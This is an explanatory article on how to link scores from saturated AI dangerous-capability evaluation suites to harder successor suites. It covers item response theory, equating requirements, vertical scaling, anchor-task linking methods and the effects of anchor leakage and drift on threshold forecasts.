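# Linking a saturated dangerous capability suite to a harder successor

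## Dangerous capability suites, thresholds and what saturation does to a score

A dangerous capability suite is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that developers and governments use to judge how close an AI model is to being able to cause serious harm. The usual areas are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and automating AI research. Cybench, a cyber suite listed in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), has 40 "capture the flag" exercises, contest problems in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. For biology, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 reports long tasks on acquiring a pathogen, a set of virology questions with images (the Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT), and a test of designing DNA fragments that evade gene synthesis companies' screening.

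In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Musheno counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm, so a task does not belong in a dangerous capability suite just because it is hard. Musheno treats a threshold as the point beyond which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor.

In policy, a capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or government has said that stronger safeguards are due. The funder Open Philanthropy described the "if-then commitments" behind this idea in early 2025. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on what a developer should do if a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists its thresholds in a table beside the matching safeguards. The first row covers models that could significantly help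 people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, and its safeguards include security against model theft and classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. OpenAI has a "High" level for cybersecurity, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes its first general-purpose model with the safeguards for that level. Google DeepMind has both an alert threshold and a Critical Capability Level. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but not the critical level.

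According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) reported that US federal agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models.

Thresholds are written in words, so someone has to decide how a suite's numerical scores bear on them. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treated a score above 0.80 on the long virology tasks as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the VCT, the reference score was the human expert average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. Such comparisons inform Anthropic's judgment about a threshold, but none settles it alone. In its policy, the company acknowledges that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will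 decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The wording of thresholds can also be unclear. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that industry thresholds often don't specify whether the model's assumed user is a novice or an expert. A forecaster who uses a score as a proxy for a threshold therefore faces uncertainty about both which evaluations will matter and what the threshold means.

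Low scores have so far been the main evidence that models lack dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from early 2025, described an implicit argument at the labs that a model too weak to do well on a biology quiz could hardly help build a bioweapon. This argument works only while models score badly. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had roughly reached the scores below which its next threshold for automated AI research could be ruled out. The company still ruled the threshold out, relying mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

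### Extending a line of scores

To estimate when a threshold will be crossed, a forecaster plots each leading model's score against its release date, fits a curve through the record-setting points, and finds the date at which the curve meets the chosen score. TakeoverBench, a public tracker of dangerous capability suites, does this with an S-shaped curve where the score has a maximum and an exponential where it has none. (Some series use a unit without a maximum, such as the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.)

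A straight line is unsuitable for extrapolating percentage scores because they can't exceed 100%, so the trend needs a scale with no upper limit. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* cites a finding by the UK's AI safety institute that success on "apprentice" cyber tasks rose from about 10% to 50% in two years. A straight line rising at that rate, 20 points a year, would reach 100% after another two and a half years and then continue into impossible scores.

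Psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities with tests, has one. An item response model estimates the abilities of test-takers and the difficulties of tasks together, from a record of successes and failures. A common form is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here p is the probability that a given model solves a given task, and exp is the exponential function. Ability is a number belonging to the model and difficulty a number belonging to the task, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, p is one half. The slope a is a property of the task: the larger it is, the more abruptly success becomes likely as ability passes difficulty. Rearranged, the formula becomes

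ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(ability − difficulty)

The left-hand side is the logit of p, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, and the scale's unit is also called the logit. With a = 1, a gain of one logit in ability multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.7. Starting from 50%, successive gains of one logit raise the success rate by less each time, to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%.

If all the tasks are equally hard and a = 1, the rise from 10% to 50% is a rise from −2.2 to 0 logits, or 1.1 logits a year. Dividing the newest model's distance from the threshold, in logits, by this yearly gain gives the forecast number of years until the threshold is reached. Assuming the pace holds, the success rate reaches 90% after two more years and 98% after about three and a half. The research group Epoch AI applied the same kind of S-curve to whole benchmarks and found frontier capability rising by about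 0.6 units a year on its own scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. It calls extending that trend a naive forecast and acknowledges that describing each model's capability with a single number is an oversimplification.

### Why the signal disappears at the ceiling

A suite is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer tells them apart. The item response model shows how this happens. The information that one task gives about a model's ability is

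a²p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as success becomes certain. If the outcomes on different tasks are independent once ability is fixed, their information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total. For a suite of 40 equally difficult tasks with a = 1, each attempted once, the figures are these:

| Success rate | Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Total information | Standard error (logits) |
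|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10.0 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 6.4 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.6 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.9 | 0.73 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.40 | 1.59 |

At a score of 50%, a rough 95% interval for the estimate is 0.6 logits either way, or about seven months of progress at 1.1 logits a year. At 98%, it is 2.2 logits either way, or two years. Each additional task solved also changes the estimate more at high scores. Solving 21 tasks instead of 20 raises it by 0.1 logits, while solving 39 instead of 38 raises it by 0.7.

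When a model solves all 40 tasks, the estimate of its ability has no upper limit. The probability of a perfect score is p^40, where p is the probability of solving each task. This keeps rising with ability, so the best-fitting ability is infinite, and abilities of 4 and 40 logits above the tasks fit the result about equally well. The score still gives a lower limit. A model about 2.6 logits above the tasks would get a perfect score only one time in twenty, so any lower ability is unlikely.

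Cybench shows the pattern. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives success rates of 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.00 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, on the 35 exercises that Anthropic could run. If the exercises are treated as equally difficult, the first two models score 2.1 and 3.2 logits. The other two have no finite value, so the difference between them can't be estimated from these scores. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to saturated, which obscured how much better the April version of Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. The gap became clear once new, unsaturated cyber benchmarks came out.

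Real suites mix easy and hard tasks, and the easy ones stop being informative first. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a formal model in which a task is most useful for comparing frontier systems when its difficulty is close to their capability, so the useful signal becomes concentrated in the hardest tasks as systems improve. Suppose 30 of the 40 tasks in a suite are four logits below a model's ability and ten are exactly at it. The model scores about 86%, which seems to leave room to measure improvement, but the ten hard tasks supply more than four fifths of the information, so the suite is in effect only ten tasks long.

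Repeated runs help a little. If failures are random, running every task ten times gives ten times the information, but if a model succeeds on every run, there is still no upper limit on the estimate of its ability. Some scoring rules make saturation worse. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reports a score of about 100% on Cybench using "pass@30", which counts a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. A task that the model solves on one attempt in ten passes that rule about 96% of the time. In the same card, Anthropic says that all its cyber evaluations are saturated and can no longer be used to track progress, although the model's single-attempt score on another of them, CyberGym, was 66%.

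Saturation can also make it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. On a test of the ability to run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

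### Ceilings below 100%

The highest score a model can reach may be lower than the maximum, because some tasks have a wrong answer key, a broken environment or a grader that rejects good work. No model can pass these tasks honestly, however capable it is. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found many of the tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a suite of software repairs, had tests that rejected working solutions. Graders can also pass bad work. Anthropic says the automatic scoring of its DNA screening test may exclude some valid approaches and pass some designs that would never yield a working virus, and it plans to drop the test.

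If two of 40 tasks are impossible, every sufficiently strong model scores 38. The suite can't set an upper bound on such a model's ability, but an item response formula that doesn't account for the impossible tasks still gives an ordinary-looking estimate of 2.9 logits with a standard error of 0.7. Stronger later models also score 38, so the plot used for forecasting shows no further progress even though the models are improving.

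### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues made the broadest count, studying 60 text-based language model benchmarks. "Benchmark" is the field's general word for a suite that many groups use. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approach the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. They use "stagnation" for scores that bunch together well below that level.

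They drew candidate benchmarks from 61 developer documents and from widely cited papers, required those taken from developers to appear in at least five reports, and added some others to fill gaps. For each benchmark, they divided the difference between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the top five scores are tied and falls toward 0 as they separate.

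Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study labels high or very high, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private gave no visible protection against saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Benchmarks with more test items were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows.

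The "nearly half" figure is less reliable than it looks. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, the index uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, which makes the noise look larger. Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, gets an index of 0.92. With all 500 items counted, the same formula gives about 0.14, which the study would label low. Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice and found that the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18.3% of them kept the same label. The index also does not check whether scores are near the maximum. LiveBench gets 0.99 with top scores of around 79%, which the study's own definition counts as stagnation.

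None of the 60 is a suite built to measure cyberattack or bioweapons capability, so the rate for dangerous capability suites has to come from other, patchier evidence. In cyber, the trend is clear enough. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, on evaluations "intended to be challenging for years" that are "saturated in months". In biology, saturation is uneven. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes written questions about the planning stage of a biological attack as saturated, while leading models score around 52% on the VCT, which is more than double the experts' 22% but still far below the maximum.

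Whether a suite can date the crossing of a threshold therefore depends on where the threshold sits on its scale. The expert score on the VCT is so low that models passed it with most of the range still ahead of them, and an ordinary trend line could have tracked the crossing. A threshold of 0.80 leaves much less room, and one such as replacing one of the world's few leading weapons specialists may lie beyond anything the existing tasks can measure. As models near the top of the old suite, each new release adds less to the forecast, until a perfect score shows only that the model's ability is somewhere above the suite's ceiling. Forecasting a threshold near or above that ceiling requires a successor suite with harder tasks and scores linked to the old scale. Until that link is made, models keep improving but the trend line gains no usable points.

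## What must hold for two suites to share one scale

Linking is any method of expressing scores from two tests on one scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit have an exact link because both measure temperature, so 35 degrees Celsius is always 95 degrees Fahrenheit. Tests seldom match that well. According to the National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a chapter on linking American school tests, any link between two tests is an estimate with some error, even when their content and format match perfectly. Mislevy (1992), in *Linking Educational Assessments*, cautioned against assuming that statistical methods can make all tests comparable. The meaning of a converted score depends on how much the two tests have in common.

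### Kinds of linking

The National Research Council, drawing on work by Mislevy and the education researcher Robert Linn, describes four kinds of linking. The strictest is equating, which applies to two versions of one test built to the same blueprint. A developer might suspect that models have seen the solutions to its 40 cyber exercises and write 40 new ones to the same specification. If the new set turns out slightly easier, equating corrects for the difference. The linear method converts a score x on test X to a score y on test Y:

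y = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

Here μ is the average score on each test and σ is the standard deviation. A score one standard deviation above average on X becomes a score one standard deviation above average on Y. Another method, equipercentile equating, matches scores that have the same percentile rank.

Vertical scaling links tests of the same ability that differ in difficulty, such as mathematics tests for successive school grades. It is the closest match to replacing a saturated suite with a harder successor. The council classes it as a form of "calibration". Moses (2025) avoids that label in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* because it can also mean fitting an item response model.

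Projection predicts a score on one test from a score on another, and the two tests need not measure the same thing. The formula is the one above with the second term multiplied by the correlation between the tests. If the correlation is 0.8, a model two standard deviations above average on the old suite has a predicted score 1.6 standard deviations above average on the successor. Projecting that prediction back onto the old suite gives 1.28 standard deviations rather than the original 2. Projected scores therefore vary less than real ones. If a forecaster projects the old scores onto the successor's scale and adds real scores after the changeover, the trend line will tend to bend at the changeover even if progress was steady.

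Moderation is the weakest kind of link. It connects tests that have different specifications and were taken by different groups, by matching either score distributions or expert judgments. For example, a panel of security specialists might decide that 70% on one cyber suite and 30% on another both describe a competent professional. The council considers such links good only for very general comparisons.

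A later framework by Paul Holland and Neil Dorans, which Moses follows, sorts links by purpose: predicting scores, aligning scales, or equating. Vertical scaling is a form of scale alignment. Only equating makes scores interchangeable, so that a user can treat a converted score as if it came from the other test.

### The requirements for equating

Holland and Dorans list five requirements for equating. A hypothetical pair of cyber suites can illustrate them. The old suite has 40 short exercises, each with one flaw to exploit, and its successor has ten long break-ins to a simulated company network.

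The two suites must measure the same construct, which is psychometricians' term for the ability or trait behind the scores. If the successor's break-in tasks also depend on planning over many hours, a model that improves only at planning will score higher on the successor but not on the old suite.

They must also be equally reliable, which means chance accounts for the same share of the variation in scores on each. Ten tasks give a noisier score than 40. If a model's true success rate is 60% on both suites, its chance of scoring below 50% is about 7% with 40 tasks and 17% with ten. A developer who wanted the model to stay under a 50% threshold would have a better chance with the shorter suite.

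Symmetry requires that converting a score to the successor's scale and back give the original score, which rules out projection. Equity requires that the evaluator's choice of suite make no difference for a model of any given ability.

The last requirement is population invariance, which means that the conversion must be the same whichever group of models the evaluator uses to compute it. School tests often fail this requirement. Moses reports that the conversion between two American college admissions tests, the ACT and the SAT, differs for women and men, largely because mathematics made up 25% of the ACT score and 50% of the SAT score being compared. Two cyber suites with different shares of cryptography and web exploits, for example, could fail in the same way if some developers' models are better at cryptography than others.

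Moses adds a sixth requirement, equal conditions of measurement. For AI models, these include the number of attempts, the computing budget and the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps). If the old scores use the best of 30 attempts and the new scores use only one, the successor will look harder than it is.

### Why a harder successor cannot be equated

In 1980 the psychometrician Frederic Lord defined equity strictly, requiring the whole distribution of converted scores to match the distribution of scores on the other test at every level of true ability. Brennan (2010), in *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating*, notes that if scores contain any chance error, only indistinguishable tests can meet this condition. Those tests don't need equating, which is why there is a saying that equating is either impossible or unnecessary.

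Psychometricians therefore also use weaker versions of equity. First-order equity requires only that, at each ability level, converted scores have the same average as scores on the other test, and second-order equity requires that they have the same spread. Brennan shows that both can hold when the true scores on the two tests are linearly related and the tests' errors meet certain conditions. When the relation is curved, both generally fail, though by less if the tests are highly reliable.

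When the successor is deliberately harder, the relationship between scores on the two suites is a curve rather than a straight line. Suppose the suites measure the same ability and each has 40 tasks of equal difficulty, but the successor's tasks are three logits harder than the old suite's. Under the item response model with a slope of 1, success rates of 50%, 80%, 90% and 98% on the old suite correspond to 5%, 17%, 31% and 71% on the successor.

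A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the successor's tasks averages 50% on the successor, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. On the old suite, it solves about 38 tasks on average and gets a perfect score one time in seven. A score of 38 converts to 49% on the successor, 39 converts to 66%, and a perfect score can only convert to 100%. The converted scores average 57%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Both the average and the spread are wrong, even though the conversion formula is exactly right and the suites measure the same thing. The problem is reversed for weak models. A model that solves half of the old tasks solves about two of the successor's, and one time in seven it solves none.

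*Lord’s Equity Theorem Revisited* finds an incorrect statistical assumption in Lord's proof, although the theorem survives because test scores are discrete. It also argues that after an "obvious relaxation" of the problem, any two tests of the same ability can be equated, whatever their reliability or length. One proposal uses a separate conversion for each level of ability. Moses objects that such conversions probably violate other requirements, including population invariance. A forecaster would also have difficulty choosing which conversion to use, because the model's ability is what the suite is supposed to estimate.

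AI evaluators who link a saturated suite to a harder one are therefore doing vertical scaling at best. With a sound link, they can tell whether newer models are more capable than older ones at what both suites measure, and roughly by how much, but not what a new model would have scored on the old suite. A threshold set at a particular score on the old suite becomes a range on the new scale.

The amount of growth is less certain than its direction. Many vertical scales built for schools in the 1980s showed scores bunching together in higher grades, as if weaker pupils were catching up. According to Moses, researchers never settled why. Possible causes included early estimation methods and tests that measured more than one ability. One specialist described vertical scales as a "ruler that bends". In a forecast, such a distortion would look like a change in the speed of AI progress.

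### One ability or several

The example above assumed that both suites measure one ability. Successors often add longer, messier tasks with many steps that can go wrong. A model that is good at finding flaws but bad at recovering from a failed step could do well on short exercises and badly on long break-ins. Better statistics can't make a link between those scores valid. Whether the suites can share a scale therefore depends on how much models' strengths diverge in practice.

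Much of the evidence favors a single scale. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiled scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Eight benchmarks had enough data to compare, and all 28 correlations among them were positive. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 90% of the variance. The usual figure for human test batteries is 40–60%. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found a figure of about 66%.

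Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a wider range of benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the work behind Epoch AI's capability scale. They fitted one capability number per model to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted numbers explained 81% of the variation in scores on average, and for those with more than 25, they explained 71%.

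But these figures partly reflect the passage of time. Krakauer acknowledges that any two benchmarks will correlate because early models tend to do badly on everything and later models tend to do well. Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyzed results from a public leaderboard of open models and concluded that the dominant factor in standard analyses appears to be a proxy for parameter count. A statistical model that separated size from capabilities fit the data better.

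A link has to place models released around the same time, and the single number describes those models less well. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 on. But the later group has only four models, which can yield at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. The drop is a reason to collect more data, but it is weak evidence of growing specialization.

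A much larger study gives firmer evidence of separate abilities. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six theories of how abilities relate across six benchmarks, using more than 4,000 models from the same kind of leaderboard. It scored each theory on how well it predicted held-out answers, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single general ability scored 0.90. A general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark scored 0.95 and had the smallest average error of the six. The general ability therefore accounts for most of the predictive accuracy, but each benchmark also measures something of its own, and a successor's scores would reflect its own separate ability from the start.

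In the analysis by Ho and colleagues, the residuals, which are the gaps between predicted and actual scores, differ by developer. Claude models scored higher than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which is multimodal (it uses more than text). Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench, and some, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored lower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal work.

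For a trend over several years, the case for one scale is stronger than the case against it, because general progress is large compared with these differences. The case is weaker around a changeover, because the ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress at the measured pace, and a modest strength in one area could reorder them. Two cyber suites should have more in common than a coding benchmark and GeoBench, but none of these studies tested a pair of cyber suites.

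### Testing the link developer by developer

An evaluator can check a particular pair of suites directly by testing population invariance. The first step is to run models from several developers on both suites and compute the link from all of them together. The second is to compute it again from each developer's models alone and compare the conversions at the scores that matter for the forecast. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced two summary measures for such comparisons. One of them, for a given old score x, is

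RMSD(x) = √( Σ w_g [e_g(x) − e(x)]² ) / σ_Y

Here e(x) is the converted score from the overall link, e_g(x) is the converted score from group g's own link, and w_g is the group's share of the test-takers. Dividing by σ_Y expresses the result in standard deviations of scores on the new suite. The other measure averages the squared differences over all scores before taking the square root.

Suppose 80% on the old suite converts to 40% on the successor when all models are pooled, and to 46%, 38% and 36% when the conversion is fitted separately to the models of three equally represented developers. If σ_Y is 20 points, the RMSD is 0.22. Because the RMSD averages across developers, it can hide a large gap between two of them, so the evaluator should also compare developers in pairs. The widest gap, between 46% and 36%, is 0.41 logits, which equals four and a half months of progress at 1.1 logits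 a year, the pace in the earlier example of apprentice cyber tasks.

Finding enough models is difficult. With four models per developer, each scoring near 80% on 40 old tasks and near 40% on 40 new ones, the difference between two developers' links has a standard error of about 0.36 logits from chance alone, so the test would usually miss a gap of 0.41 logits. Running every task several times reduces this noise, but it doesn't make four models representative of everything a developer will release later. Finding "no significant difference" with so few models is therefore weak support for the link.

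The comparison is also worth repeating by release date and after each new generation of models. The National Research Council warns that links that look good at first often fail soon afterward. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the states' own tests than on the national assessment, apparently because teaching had shifted toward the material on the state tests. A link made before that shift would have overstated pupils' later performance on the national assessment. The same could happen to a cyber suite if developers train models on similar exercises or if its tasks leak.

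## Linking through tasks kept in both suites

Anchor tasks are those an evaluator keeps unchanged when moving from an old suite to its successor. Since the tasks are identical, a change in their estimated difficulty should reflect a change of scale, and the evaluator can use that change to convert results from one suite to the other. School testing has long relied on this method, and according to Moses, the SAT first used it in 1941.

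The method depends on parameter invariance. *IRT Equating using mirt*, a tutorial on linking school tests, explains that anchors fitting an item response model should have the same difficulties whichever students take them, apart from estimation error and a linear change of scale. For AI, if one exercise was two logits harder than another for 2024 models, it should still be two logits harder for 2026 models.

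### From two sets of difficulties to one scale

The evaluator chooses anchor tasks from the old suite and copies them into the successor with the same instructions, files, tools, scoring rules and compute limits. The evaluator then calibrates each suite by fitting an item response model to its results, which come from AI models of the time for the old suite and from later AI models for the new one.

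The two calibrations usually give different numbers for the same anchor, because an item response model has no natural zero or unit. Software often sets the average ability of the models in a calibration to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. If the newer models are more capable, an unchanged anchor gets a lower difficulty on the new scale, because it is easier relative to that group's average. A straight line converts new values to old ones:

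old value = A × new value + B

The simplest way to find the line is the mean/sigma method, for which Weeks (2010), in *plink*, gives these formulas:

A = σ_old / σ_new

B = μ_old − A × μ_new

Here μ_old and σ_old are the mean and standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties on the old scale, and μ_new and σ_new are the same quantities on the new scale. The line that fits the anchors' difficulties also converts the models' abilities.

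Suppose five anchors have old difficulties of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 and new difficulties of −2.0, −1.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.2. The means are 1 and −0.4, and the standard deviations are 1.41 and 1.13. The slope A is therefore 1.25 and the intercept B is 1.5. A model with an ability of 2.0 on the new scale has an ability of 1.25 × 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.0 on the old one. If the old scale's unit is the logit, the model is one logit above the hardest anchor, a level the old suite could barely have measured.

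Mean/sigma uses only the tasks' difficulties and, as Weeks points out, leaves out their slopes (the a in the item response formula), which also change with the scale. The mean/mean method instead sets A to the anchors' average slope on the new scale divided by their average slope on the old one.

Two other methods compare the anchors' item response curves, which plot the chance of success against ability. With the right A and B, an anchor's curve from the new calibration should match the old one after conversion. The Haebara method chooses the A and B that minimize the squared gaps between each anchor's two curves, summed over all the anchors and a range of abilities. The Stocking-Lord method first adds the anchors' curves together within each calibration, which gives the expected number of anchors solved at each ability, and then minimizes the squared gap between the two totals. An anchor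 that has become easier can therefore cancel out one that has become harder under Stocking-Lord, while both count against the fit under Haebara.

Stocking and Lord's *Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory* (1982) presents their method as using more of the information in the calibrations than mean/sigma does. This matters for a nearly saturated suite because a model of ability 0 is almost certain to succeed at tasks of difficulty −6 and −8 alike, so the two tasks' curves are nearly identical at that ability. Mean/sigma would still treat the two-unit difference as real and let it change the slope of the line.

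### Calibrating together or apart

The evaluator can calibrate both suites together by putting every run into one table, leaving blanks where a model did not attempt a task, and fitting the item response model once. Psychometricians call this concurrent calibration. Each anchor has a single difficulty, so all the tasks and models come out on one scale without any conversion. This method makes full use of the data if the anchors are stable. However, refitting the model with each new batch of results can change the ability estimates already published for older models.

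Another option is to fix the anchors at their old difficulties and estimate only the new tasks' difficulties and the new models' abilities. This keeps published results unchanged, but it treats the old difficulties as exact when they are estimates too. Versions of the curve methods that compare the curves on only one scale make the same assumption, which is why Haebara proposed a symmetric version that compares them on both.

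Moses reports that joint calibration gives vertical scales with less variation in scores than separate calibration, so the choice of procedure could make progress look faster or slower and change the forecast. Separate calibration is the safest starting point because it gives two difficulty estimates for every anchor, which lets the evaluator see which anchors have changed. The other two procedures give each anchor a single difficulty, so part of any change ends up in the estimates of the models' abilities.

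All these procedures require results for each task, but most published AI results are totals. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should release results item by item, because readers can't tell from a rising average whether models have become more capable or have seen the questions. They have started a public repository for such data. Without results for each task, outside forecasters can't build an anchor link or check one that a developer has made.

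### What one leaked anchor does

Suppose solutions to the hardest of the five anchors get into the newer models' training data. Those models then solve it more often, so its difficulty on the new scale is estimated at −0.8 instead of 1.2. The anchors' mean difficulty on that scale falls to −0.8 and their standard deviation to 0.80. Mean/sigma linking then gives a slope of 1.77 and an intercept of 2.41, and a model with a new-scale ability of 2.0 converts to about 5.95 on the old scale instead of 4.0. At the earlier pace of 1.1 logits a year, the error equals 21 months of progress.

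Rearranging the conversion shows why a single task can do so much damage:

old ability = μ_old + A × (new ability − μ_new)

The leak lowers the anchors' new mean, so the model appears to be 2.8 units above them instead of 2.4. It also narrows the anchors' spread, which raises the slope that multiplies this distance. An error in the slope matters more the further a model is above the anchors, and models tested on a harder successor will usually be well above them.

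A more cautious link allows only a shift. It sets A to 1 and uses the difference between the anchors' means. The three simple methods compare as follows, assuming that the leak leaves the tasks' own slopes unchanged:

| Link | Converted ability without the leak | Converted ability with the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Mean/sigma | 4.0 | 5.95 |
| Mean/mean | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Shift only | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The leak moves the shift-only result by only 0.4 logits, and here it happens to move it toward the right answer. The result was already 0.6 logits too low because the two scales have different units. A shift is the correct link when both calibrations set every task's slope to 1, because the unit is then the logit in both. When slopes vary and anchors are scarce, the evaluator has to weigh a known bias against the risk of a much larger error. Reporting both results at least shows how much the forecast depends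 on that choice.

### Which tasks are worth keeping

A task's difficulty, like a model's ability, is easiest to estimate when the model has an even chance of success. Suppose 20 models of known ability each attempt an anchor task once. If each has a 50% chance of success, the estimated difficulty has a standard error of about 0.45 logits. If each has a 98% chance, the standard error is 1.6 logits, and two times in three all 20 will succeed, in which case the estimate has no lower limit. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) calibrated more than 5,000 safety questions on 192 language models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They describe items that every model passes, or that every model fails, as useless.

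Adding older models to the successor's calibration does little to make these easy anchors more useful for linking. The older models fail nearly all of the successor's new tasks, so their results show how difficult the anchors are relative to one another, but not how much easier the anchors are than the new tasks.

The most useful tasks to keep in both suites are the hardest ones from the old suite, which frontier models still sometimes fail. A nearly saturated suite has few of these, and many may be faulty. A task can look hard because it is demanding or because its grader rejects good work, as happened with some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the best models fail only four tasks in a 40-task suite, and two of those four are broken, half of the apparently hardest tasks are broken.

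A task may be flawed if strong models do no better on it than weak ones. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, cites work in which up to 84% of the questions flagged for odd statistics had real errors, such as wrong answer keys or grading bugs. Someone still has to inspect each flagged task, since an unusual but sound task can also produce odd statistics.

Choosing the hardest tasks as anchors also biases the link. The old difficulties are estimates, and some tasks look hard partly because models had bad luck on them. Those tasks will tend to look easier on the next calibration, so the link will overstate the new models' ability. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the anchors using one set of the old models' runs and estimate their difficulties using a fresh set of runs from the same models.

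Psychometricians have a long-standing rule for the number of anchor items, which Moses gives as at least 20 items, or 20% of the test. For a 40-task suite, 20% is eight tasks, which may be more than a saturated suite can supply. Anchors from the same source also provide less independent evidence than the same number from different sources. If five subtasks all require the model to get into the same simulated network, a change to that network affects all five.

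Moses also recommends that anchors have about the same average difficulty as the whole test, though not necessarily the same spread. That advice suits two versions of one test, but no set of anchors can match the average difficulty of both an old suite and a successor whose tasks are three logits harder. Vertical scales for schools often use material shared by neighboring grades, which is hard for younger pupils and easy for older ones.

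The spread of the anchors' difficulties matters more when the evaluator also has to estimate the slope. Five anchors bunched near the old suite's ceiling can determine a shift, but the slope depends on the differences in difficulty between them, which would be mostly noise. It therefore helps to keep some tasks that the new models solve about 80% of the time, which are still informative, as well as the hardest ones.

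The anchors should also cover the suite's content. In *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, Mazzeo and von Davier expect the trends PISA measures to vary with the questions used, and they recommend more linking questions, covering the whole subject. Such coverage is hard to get from the tasks that models still fail in a saturated cyber suite. If those tasks are mostly cryptography puzzles, the link will mainly reflect progress in cryptography. The converted ability estimates will then be wrong if other skills are improving at a different rate.

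### How anchors drift

An anchor drifts when its difficulty changes for reasons unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure. The Stanford textbook lists this among the problems that AI evaluation researchers have barely begun to address.

Leakage into training data is the most obvious cause. Testing agencies limit it with "external" anchors, which don't count toward scores, so an agency can publish the scored questions and keep the anchors secret. An AI evaluator could do the same with a successor, but has less control over anchors from an old suite that has been public for years.

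Repairs to scoring also cause drift. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects half of all correct solutions to a task. A model that solves the task 80% of the time gets credit only 40% of the time. Once the evaluator fixes the grader, the model gets credit 80% of the time, and the task appears 1.8 logits easier. If the evaluator has saved the old models' work, it can rescore that work with the fixed grader and keep the task as an anchor. Otherwise, it has to treat the repaired task as a new one. An evaluator that keeps some tasks and revises others, as the research group METR has done with its time-horizon suites, can use only the unrevised ones as anchors.

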